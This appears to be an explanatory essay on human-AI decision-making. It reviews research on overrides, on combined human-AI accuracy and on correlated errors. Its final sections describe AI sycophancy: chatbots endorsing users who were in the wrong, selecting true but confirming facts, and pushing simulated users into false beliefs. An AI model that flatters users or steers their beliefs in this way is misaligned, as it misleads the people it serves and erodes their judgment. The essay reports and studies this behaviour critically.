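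Critics add that a risk score doesn't help a court decide what to do about the risk. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* (2023), by the human rights research group HRDAG, quotes a public defender who complains that the tools count risk factors without accounting for why someone might miss court. A defendant who has no way to get to the courthouse may need transport more than detention.

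The judges' leniency towards young people raises a different problem, because it doesn't depend on any error in the score. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, on the grounds that young people are less to blame for what they do. The risk of reoffending is only one consideration in sentencing, so a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still override the score because they think prison would be unjust.

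Whether the tool was aligned therefore depends on whose intentions count. Virginia wanted to divert a large share of low-risk offenders from jail and prison, and judges frustrated that aim by refusing more than half of the recommended diversions. But many may have been pursuing other aims that the law also recognises. This makes risk scores a poor example of an aligned tool that people wrongly reject. CheXpert is a better example, because the radiologists and the AI at least had the same task.

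The argument about youth doesn't excuse overrides that treat Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, because nobody defends that as a legitimate aim of sentencing. Such overrides could be justified only if judges knew something relevant about those particular defendants that the score left out.

### How to tell useful overrides from harmful ones

For a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. The surgery's AI was right on 800 of 1,000 messages. The receptionist overrode it on 120 of them and was right on 80, so her overrides helped. If she had picked 120 messages to override at random, she would have been right on only about 24. If some mistakes do more harm than others, a study should weight them accordingly.

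It is hard to find out whether the person or the AI was right. If a judge jails someone whom the tool rated low-risk, nobody can observe what that person would have done if free. Hospitals have a similar problem, since doctors order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Economists call this the selective labels problem. Agarwal and colleagues got around it by having the panel of specialists assess every patient, whatever the radiologists had decided. Their main results held under several other definitions of the right answer, but even a good panel can be wrong. Goulas and colleagues avoided the problem by creating exercises with a known correct mark, which is harder to do for bail decisions.

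Researchers can also test whether people know something that the AI doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues did this directly, by having each radiologist assess some X-rays with the clinical history and some without it. Stevenson and Doleac had to do it indirectly, by building their own risk score from court records and checking whether judges' overrides tracked it. The overrides didn't, so there was no sign that judges were spotting risks that the official score had missed. But this test can't detect anything absent from the records, such as a sister in the courtroom who has offered the defendant a job.

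The same approach works for overrides that favour one group. If judges are harsher to some defendants because of private knowledge, those defendants should, when released, reoffend more than others with the same score. If they reoffend at the same rate or less, the harshness looks like bias. This comparison needs care because judges choose whom to release.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all of them.

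The fall might mean that the radiologists had learned to stop rejecting good advice, or that they had stopped checking it. Patient mortality didn't change, which is reassuring, but mortality is an insensitive measure when most scans show no clot. The wide differences between radiologists suggest that some were overriding the AI too often or too rarely, unless they were reading very different scans. To settle these questions, researchers would need independent readings of the disputed scans and of a sample on which the radiologist and the AI agreed.

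## When a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two

The surgery's receptionist sometimes follows the AI's mistakes and sometimes overturns its right answers. If she does either often enough, the surgery would make fewer errors if one of them sorted the messages alone. Hundreds of experiments have compared people with and without an AI's help. In those that also tested the AI by itself, the pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

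### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The analysis didn't cover the AI systems' motives. The systems were aligned only to the extent that they were accurate, and their accuracy varied. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave its output first and a person made the final decision.

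The tasks ranged from classifying images to writing code, so the raw scores weren't comparable. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to an effect size called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores,

with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If receptionists' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, *g* = 0.5 would mean that the pair was 5 points more accurate.

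| The pair compared with | *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the person and the AI | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 |

With that 10-point spread, the pair would be 6.4 points more accurate than receptionists alone, but 2.3 points less accurate than the receptionist or the AI alone, whichever was better. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of the result at any particular surgery.

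Two tasks from one experiment illustrate the difference between stronger and weaker human partners. Both used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI did alone. When they classified birds, they got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

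Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. This hypothesis is plausible because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to override the AI mainly where it is wrong.

The type of task also mattered. In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, as the receptionist does when she sorts messages. In creation tasks, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or a picture. Working together led to a loss on decision tasks and a gain on creation tasks. The gain was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that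 an AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and one answer had to be chosen. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI, but the losses also appear with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. On average, people again did better with AI than alone (*g* = +0.53), and the pair again did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.35). The earlier meta-analysis had given some reason to hope that the losses were disappearing, because it found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 (*Confirmation bias*, 2025).

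The second figure is based on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. AI agents also did nearly all of the searching and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, with small checks by the researchers. Still, better AI has evidently not solved the problem by itself. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

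Both analyses use a demanding baseline, the party that scored higher in each experiment. That party may have been partly lucky, and a surgery wouldn't know in advance whether to rely on the person or the AI.

### Whether people could learn to do better

Participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies gave participants this feedback.

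In those ten studies, which gave feedback, pairs scored *g* = +0.12 relative to the better of the person and the AI alone, compared with −0.17 in studies without feedback. The estimated difference was 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69.

Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people received feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they did not. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. This could explain why, in the dermatology study, fluent explanations led laypeople to accept wrong diagnoses they could not check.

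The evidence for this is weak. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and the interval for their average gain includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. But most studies reported only average performance over a whole session, which would hide any improvement towards the end. In three studies with data on each case, participants learned to follow an AI that was better than they were when the task gave them informative signals.

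The receptionist works with her AI for months, so she has more chance to learn than someone who sees 30 cases in a laboratory. But she rarely hears about the mistakes she misses, and Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

### When two checkers miss the same hazards

Some people expect combining a person and an AI system to make decisions safer, even though the two together often do worse than the better of them alone. This expectation comes from engineering, where a second imperfect check can greatly reduce the number of failures.

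*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) applies this reasoning to laboratory safety. The benchmark LabSafety Bench tested whether AI models could identify hazards in scientific laboratories. Its creators concluded that the models were unsafe to deploy, partly because none exceeded 70% accuracy. Radpour objects that a laboratory would use the AI alongside a researcher, who also misses hazards.

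Suppose the researcher finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%. The AI is trying to help and is accurate most of the time, but no more than that. If their errors are independent, the share of hazards that both miss is

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Together they miss only 6% of hazards, compared with 20% for the researcher alone. If a tired researcher on a night shift finds only 50%, the pair misses 15%. By this calculation, an AI that fails the benchmark could prevent most of the accidents a person would have allowed.

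The calculation depends on the two making different mistakes. Correlated errors are mistakes that two judges tend to make on the same cases. Let *h* and *a* be the shares of hazards that the person and the AI find, and let *φ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. Then

share missed by both = (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*) + *φ* × √[*h*(1 − *h*) × *a*(1 − *a*)].

| Correlation between errors | Hazards both miss | Share of the AI's misses that the person catches |
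|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 80% |
| 0.41 | 13.5% | 55% |
| 0.76 (the highest possible here) | 20% | 33% |

At the highest correlation, the AI finds nothing the researcher would have missed. At a correlation of 0.41, it still prevents about a third of the researcher's misses, which is useful but much less than one would expect from the 6%.

Radpour recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects an AI's errors to be largely uncorrelated with lapses of human attention, since an AI doesn't get tired or used to bad habits. That is plausible for some hazards, but others, such as an invisible static charge, are hard for everyone to notice. The person and the AI may also rely on the same incomplete description of the experiment. And if the person sees the AI's answer first, they may stop looking for what it didn't mention. In the example, the pair does worse than the researcher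 alone if the researcher catches less than a third of what the AI misses.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher acts on every hazard the AI finds, and it ignores false alarms. If each of them independently flagged 10% of harmless procedures by mistake, stopping whenever either objected would halt 19% of harmless procedures. Radpour considers a false alarm minor compared with a missed hazard. That is reasonable for explosions, but a surgery can offer only a limited number of same-day calls, and false alarms would use some of them up.

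Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, measured whether people and language models make different mistakes when forecasting real events and the results of social science experiments. They found that human and model errors were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it.

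They also worked out why this makes an AI's advice hard to use. Imagine a forecaster who sees an AI's prediction but doesn't know how accurate the AI is. If she did know, she could benefit from any useful information the AI added to her own. Without that knowledge, she needs to allow for the worst case. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let

- *δ* be the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's predictions and the truth,
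- *γ* be the largest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's errors and her own, and
- *s* be the share of the variance in her own predictions that comes from error.

She can be sure of gaining from the AI only if

*γ* < *δ* × *s*.

If the errors aren't positively correlated, *γ* is zero or less, and any AI meets the condition as long as she knows that it tracks the truth at all. If the errors are positively correlated, the condition gets harder to meet the better her predictions are. For example, when a fifth of the variance in her predictions is error, *γ* must be less than a fifth of *δ*. Byun and Wilder therefore see reliance on the AI in this situation as a step towards automation, because it is justified mostly by the person's own weakness.

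### Why no simple rule for combining answers is safe to assume

No sensible rule, such as trusting whoever is more confident, is guaranteed to help the receptionist and the AI do better. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, and it holds even if both judges know exactly how confident they should be.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no questions and two or more judges, who each state a probability that the answer is yes. It uses these definitions:

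- A judge is *calibrated* if the stated probabilities match the facts. Of all the messages that a calibrated receptionist calls 80% likely to be urgent, 80% are urgent.
- A *collaboration strategy* is any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes or a no, without using chance.
- A strategy is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible setting with calibrated judges.
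- A strategy is *non-collaborative* if it always gives the same judge's answer, except possibly when some judge states exactly 0% or 100%. (If that judge says exactly 50%, the strategy must always resolve the tie the same way.)

The theorem is that every reliable strategy is non-collaborative. Reliability only requires doing no worse than the worse judge, but any strategy that really draws on both judges will do worse than that in some situations.

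Suppose the surgery gets 22 messages, four of them urgent. The receptionist and the AI have read different parts of the patients' records. For each message, the surgery follows whichever of them gives a probability of urgency further from 50%.

| Messages | Urgent? | Receptionist's probability | AI's probability | The more confident judge's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 67% | 20% | Not urgent (wrong) |
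| 2 | Yes | 20% | 67% | Not urgent (wrong) |
| 1 | No | 67% | 0% | Not urgent |
| 1 | No | 0% | 67% | Not urgent |
| 8 | No | 20% | 0% | Not urgent |
| 8 | No | 0% | 20% | Not urgent |

Both judges are calibrated (67% stands for two-thirds). The receptionist gives three messages a 67% chance of being urgent, and two of them are. She gives ten messages a 20% chance, and two of those are urgent. None of the messages she puts at 0% are urgent. All of these figures are the same for the AI. Working alone, each would find two of the four urgent messages and classify 19 of the 22 messages correctly. Following whichever judge is more confident about each message gets only 18 right, because it misses all four urgent ones.

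The surgery might then switch to treating a message as urgent whenever either judge thinks it probably is. That would have got 20 right. But suppose next month brings 26 messages, of which 18 are urgent:

- For 16 urgent messages, one judge says 67% and the other says 100%.
- For two urgent messages, one says 20% and the other says 100%.
- For eight messages that aren't urgent, one says 67% and the other says 20%.

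If the receptionist and the AI split each group evenly between the two roles, both are again calibrated, but the new rule now does worse than either.

| | 22 messages | 26 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist alone | 19 right | 21 right |
| AI alone | 19 right | 21 right |
| Follow the more confident judge | 18 right | 26 right |
| Urgent if either judge thinks so | 20 right | 18 right |
| Follow the receptionist unless the AI is certain | 20 right | 22 right |

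When one judge gives 67% and the other gives 20%, the message is always urgent in the first month and never urgent in the second. The surgery can't tell from the two numbers which month it is in. Calibration measures how often each judge is right overall, but the surgery needs to know how often each is right when the other disagrees.

The last row of the table uses the exception in the theorem. One judge makes all the decisions, and the other steps in only when certain that the first is wrong. This can't reduce accuracy, because a calibrated judge who states 0% or 100% is never wrong, whatever anyone else thinks. Being 95% sure isn't enough. Suppose the AI gives 100 messages a 95% chance of being urgent, and the receptionist disagrees about five of them. Those may be the five that aren't urgent, in which case the AI would be wrong to overrule the receptionist on any of them. In practice,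 people and AI systems are sometimes wrong when they claim to be certain, so a surgery that used this rule would need to check how often that happened.

The theorem rules out a guarantee for anyone who knows only the judges' probabilities, but it doesn't imply that combining judges usually makes things worse. Peng and colleagues point out that combinations succeed in other fields because the judges' errors are independent or because somebody has learned from past cases when to trust each judge. It is hard to ensure that a person and an AI make independent errors, but the surgery could keep records of what happened when the two disagreed, and deferral systems learn from such records. A receptionist who reads the message and the AI's reasons also has more information than the two probabilities.

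The result is about accuracy on yes-or-no questions and may not hold for other goals. If the surgery wanted probabilities instead and scored them by their squared error, the average of the two judges' figures would never score worse than the worse judge's. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method for combining sets of possible answers, such as a list of diagnoses that should include the right one. In its tests, the combined sets were consistently better than those from people or AI alone, though somebody would still have to choose from the list.

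### People and models judging AI behaviour

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much a good combination could gain. The researchers collected 3,957 questions, most of which resemble the work of overseeing AI systems, such as judging whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The rest include factual and reasoning questions. The researchers recruited 416 people online and combined three people's answers to each question by vote.

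They compared these answers with those of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Nothing in the study suggests that the models weren't trying to answer correctly, but they were often wrong, so they were aligned in intention more than in accuracy. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that models found hard, since a human partner can't improve the answers of an AI that gets everything right. Both models are also well behind today's best.

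People got 62.5% of the questions right and Sonnet got 65.3% right.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7% the opportunity, because using the people's answer in those cases would correct the model's error, and the 15.5% the risk, because using it there would replace a right answer with a wrong one. Someone who always knew which answer to use would get 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0% right. The gain over the better party cannot exceed the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

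The errors were correlated here too. People and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the questions, rather than the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. Even so, people made better partners for a model than another model did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the people overall, but the people corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions.

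The figure of 78% overstates what anyone could achieve, because some right answers are lucky guesses. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a coin toss would have been right on about half of those Sonnet got wrong. That would count as an opportunity of about 17%, more than the people's 12.7%, but nobody could use it. Many of the questions weren't yes-or-no, and voting removes some of the luck, but an unknown part of the 12.7% is probably unusable too.

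The researchers then tried two ways of using AI to help people. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Sonnet's suggestions | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy overall | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
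| Where that model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| Where that model was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people who saw the model's suggestions were right much less often on the questions that the model got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of all questions that the person got right and the model got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. Even someone who always picked the better of the two answers would now get only about 72% right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss almost all of this loss.

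In one question, a trading program bought shares after receiving insider tips, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. According to the answer key, the report wasn't deceptive, and three people who answered without help agreed. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included the right answer, and all three called the report deceptive. They were less confident than the people without help, but they chose the answer Sonnet preferred, although the display didn't show which one that was.

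These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so those who took the assisted version may have differed from those who didn't. The assistants also couldn't search the web, whereas the models that took the test could for two sets of factual questions. On one of those sets, accuracy fell by 26 points with Sonnet's suggestions, perhaps because the suggestions were poor. Randomised experiments such as the one with physicians in Pakistan show that wrong advice can lower accuracy, so a similar effect is plausible here, but its size is uncertain.

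Shi and colleagues also tested routing rules, which try to choose the better of the two answers to each question without changing either. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better party. Some combinations gained a few points and others lost accuracy.

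The rules failed because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the people was a weaker guide, at 64%. Sonnet also made some errors consistently, approving some unsafe tasks in all five of its attempts at the robot questions. One rule treated this consistency as confidence and kept Sonnet's answer, so it lost 39 corrections that people would have made.

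### Falling short is different from being unsafe

Comparing the pair with its members doesn't show how much serious harm still occurs. If an AI is right 99.9% of the time and the pair 99.8%, the pair does worse than the AI but may be safe enough. The bird classifiers did better with the AI than either party did alone, but they were still wrong about one bird in ten, an error rate that no surgery could accept when handling urgent messages.

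The kind of error matters too. In the month with 26 messages, treating a message as urgent whenever either judge thought so was the least accurate option in the table. But all eight of its errors were unnecessary calls, while the receptionist and the AI would each have missed one urgent message alone. A surgery that considers a missed heart attack much worse than an unnecessary call could sensibly choose the less accurate rule. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average.

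That argument works only if people prevent those errors, and an average can hide whether they do. When Shi and colleagues asked people to judge detailed plans for household robots, people without help recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while those with AI help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method. The AI help did make people better at approving safe plans. But for someone who has to live with the robot, the harm from missing more unsafe plans could easily outweigh the convenience of having more safe ones approved.

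Letting the better of the two decide alone may not be an option. The law may require a person to make the decision, or nobody may yet have shown that the AI can handle unusual cases. The surgery then has to choose between the receptionist with the AI and the receptionist without it, and in most experiments people did better with AI than without it. Radpour cites clinical research in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. Those patients were better off than with doctors alone, even if the AI by itself would have made fewer mistakes.

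## When the AI agrees with a mistaken user

An AI's good advice helps the surgery only if the receptionist follows it, so the surgery may want an AI that she trusts. People tend to trust an AI that agrees with them. But an AI that agrees with her when she is wrong can't correct her, and she may become more confident that she is right.

### Buying trust with agreement

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models this problem mathematically. It uses "aligned" to describe an AI that agrees with the person's own judgement when the person feels sure.

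In their model, people who feel confident about a case keep their own answer, whatever the AI recommends. The more often the AI contradicts them on these cases, the less likely they are to follow it on the remaining, hard ones. If it contradicts them on 30% of their confident cases, they follow it on 70% of the hard ones. So if the receptionist is sure about coughs but unsure about chest pain, and the AI often contradicts her about coughs, she will be less likely to follow its advice on chest pain.

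The errors that the person and the AI make together are then

joint errors = *C* + *M* + (*H* − *M*) × *k*,

where

- *C* is the errors the person makes on confident cases,
- *M* is the errors the AI alone would make on the hard cases,
- *H* is the errors the person alone would make on the hard cases, and
- *k* is the share of confident cases on which the AI contradicts the person.

*C*, *M* and *H* are shares of all cases. If the person always followed the AI on hard cases, only *C* and *M* would remain. The last term is the error added by lost trust, because when the person ignores the AI on a hard case, their own chance of error replaces the AI's. The better the AI is on hard cases, the larger *H* − *M* becomes, and the more error each contradiction adds through lost trust.

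The formula doesn't include the AI's accuracy on confident cases. The person ignores the AI's advice in those cases, so only whether the AI agrees with them matters.

Suppose the receptionist alone gets 40% of the hard messages wrong. The table applies the formula to those messages only, so *C* drops out.

| The AI | Its own errors on hard messages | How often it contradicts her when she is sure | How often she follows it on hard messages | Joint errors on hard messages |
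|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10% | 30% | 70% | 19% |
| Less accurate, more agreeable | 15% | 5% | 95% | 16% |
| Copies her | 40% | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Agrees when she is sure, accurate otherwise | 10% | 0% | 100% | 10% |

The user follows the accurate AI's answer 70% of the time and otherwise relies on her own judgment, which is wrong 40% of the time, so she makes 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19% errors. She trusts the copying AI completely, but it is useless because it only repeats her own answers. Some agreement still helps, since she makes fewer mistakes with the AI that is wrong 15% of the time than with the one that is wrong 10% of the time.

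An AI can contradict a user because it is wrong or because she is. If the AI never errs on yes-or-no questions, a contradiction rate of 30% would mean that she is wrong in 30% of the cases she feels sure about. If she were wrong in only 5% of them, the error rate on the hard messages with the same AI would be 11.5% instead of 19%. In this model, the people whose confidence is least justified therefore lose the most from an honest AI.

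### One model or two

Amin and colleagues prove that a single model may not be able to provide the seemingly obvious answer in the last row of the table. Their theorem concerns a developer who adjusts a model to agree more with people on cases where they are confident. If the adjustment also makes the model less accurate on hard cases, the theorem sets a minimum loss of accuracy for each bit of added agreement. This minimum grows without limit as the model approaches the greatest agreement it can reach, because each further adjustment adds less and less agreement while still reducing accuracy. It also grows as people's confident answers get closer to guesses.

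In their simulation of college admissions, the conflict comes from differences between two groups of applicants. Assessors feel sure about privileged applicants, whose test scores are a better guide to their potential than school grades. They are less sure about underprivileged applicants, whose grades are the better guide. A simple model that weighs scores and grades the same way for everyone can't suit both groups.

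Amin and colleagues conclude that "one model is not enough", but that conclusion depends on how flexible the model is. A model that could tell the two kinds of applicant apart could weigh their scores differently, and the conflict would disappear. The theorem assumes that the two goals have different best settings, which is plausible for a small model but less obviously true of a large one.

They propose training two models as a remedy. One learns to reproduce people's answers on cases where they feel confident, and the other learns the correct answers on hard cases. For each case, a switch shows the person the advice of whichever model is more confident, so the system does not need a measure of the person's own confidence.

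The remedy was tested on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which they often confuse. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Source of advice | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, trained for accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree on confident cases | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained for hard cases | 61.0% | 70.0% |
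| Single model trained for joint accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models with a switch | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People did worse with the agreeable model than with no AI. Joint accuracy was six percentage points higher with two models than with the standard model, a relative gain that Amin and colleagues report as "up to 9%". But the two-model system alone would have been right 82.6% of the time, more often than people were when using it.

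No one in this test received advice. The researchers estimated people's answers and confidence from 4,644 labels that volunteers or workers had given to 500 images, then used their own formula to decide when a simulated person would follow the AI. The test therefore shows how much the remedy would help if people behaved as the researchers assumed, but not whether people do behave that way.

That assumption matters for safety because the remedy agrees with people when they feel sure, even when they are wrong. This does no harm only if they would have ignored a correction anyway. Suppose the receptionist is certain that the man who always exaggerates can wait, but this time he is having a heart attack. The agreeable model confirms her view. If an answer of "today" would have made her look again even one time in ten, the system has removed that chance to catch the mistake. She might also stop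 trusting the system if she learned that it was designed to agree with her to keep her trust.

### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Chatbots can develop sycophancy, or agreement at the expense of accuracy, even if developers don't intend it. One reason is that chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreeable answers highly.

Not all agreement is sycophantic. If the receptionist tells the AI that a patient has had the same chest pain for ten years and a cardiologist has investigated it, the AI should become more willing to agree that the message can wait. *Pander Score* (2026) distinguishes this kind of agreement from sycophancy about facts, which it defines as support for a claim that follows the user's apparent opinion, beyond the effect of any new evidence the user has given.

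Personal advice is harder to judge because there is often no agreed fact. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models' replies with human judgements. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of actions involving things like deception or forgery.

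The flattery can be hard to recognise. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had blamed the person in their position, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot. The agreeable chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

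After talking about their own conflicts, participants with the agreeable chatbot felt 25% more "in the right" than those with the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeable ones. People trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

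Participants also rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to want to use the same source again. A developer who measured success by ratings and return visits would conclude that the agreeable chatbot was better.

These experiments compare endorsement with disapproval, so they don't show what would have happened without AI. Disapproving replies may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Nobody independently judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right. The experiments are good evidence that a chatbot's agreement influences how people see their own conflicts, but weaker evidence that a typical conversation leaves them with a worse view than they started with.

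### How true statements can mislead

An AI can be sycophantic without lying. In an experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers, which was that all three are even. They saw 2-4-6, told a chatbot their guess, and received another example. They did this for three rounds.

Suppose someone guesses that the rule is "numbers that go up by two". A chatbot choosing an example to fit this guess can offer 8-10-12, which also obeys the real rule. The example is valid, but it doesn't help the person tell the two rules apart. A random set of even numbers, such as 14-2-8, would rule out the guess.

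| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets that obey the rule | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, with instructions to be enthusiastic and validating | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The unmodified GPT-5.1 chatbot in the last row did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. Batista and Griffiths explain this with Bayes' rule. A person who assumes that the examples are a fair sample will treat each one that fits their guess as support for it. But the AI chose the examples because of the guess, so the person is counting their own opinion as evidence. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes the same danger for students, who may defer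 to an AI's feedback without realising that it depends on their own earlier answers.

This also undermines the case for a second checker. An AI that echoes the receptionist gets the same messages wrong, so its errors are correlated with hers even if it could have sorted those messages correctly without knowing her view.

Solving three rounds of number puzzles is very different from coming to believe that vaccines are dangerous. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies longer conversations by simulating a user who handles evidence perfectly. Reports of people becoming convinced of bizarre ideas after long exchanges with chatbots prompted the study.

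In the simulation, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out 50% sure. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it, like a news report of a rare allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot tells her one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random, whereas a truthful but sycophantic one picks a fact that supports what she has just said, if it has one.
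4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked at random.

Consider a truthful chatbot that is sycophantic every time. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her unless both facts point to safety, so she hears a misleading fact with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%. An impartial chatbot would give her one only 40% of the time. If she says vaccines are safe, she hears a misleading fact only when both facts mislead, with probability 0.4² = 16%. When *p* is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous,

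chance that the next fact misleads her = 0.16 + 0.48*p*.

This passes 50% when *p* reaches about 71%. Above that, the conversation pushes her further from the truth on average, even though every fact in it is true. Each misleading fact multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5, so she will be more than 99% sure that they are once she has heard 12 more misleading facts than accurate ones.

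There is no such tipping point if fewer than about 42% of the replies are sycophantic, since the facts then favour the truth on average whatever she believes. An unlucky run can still mislead her, and sycophancy makes such a run more likely. Chandra and colleagues give a rough estimate that 50% to 70% of leading models' replies are sycophantic. In their simulations of 100-round conversations, a truthful chatbot misled users less often than one that could invent facts. But even when only 10% of its replies were sycophantic, the truthful chatbot led significantly more users to 99% confidence in the falsehood than an impartial chatbot did.

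The user wrongly assumes that the chatbot picks facts at random, so an obvious remedy is to warn her. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. She did much better than the unwarned user, but when at least 20% of the truthful sycophantic chatbot's replies were sycophantic, it still misled her more often than an impartial chatbot did. It even misled her more often than a chatbot that invented facts, probably because a selection of true facts looks less suspicious.

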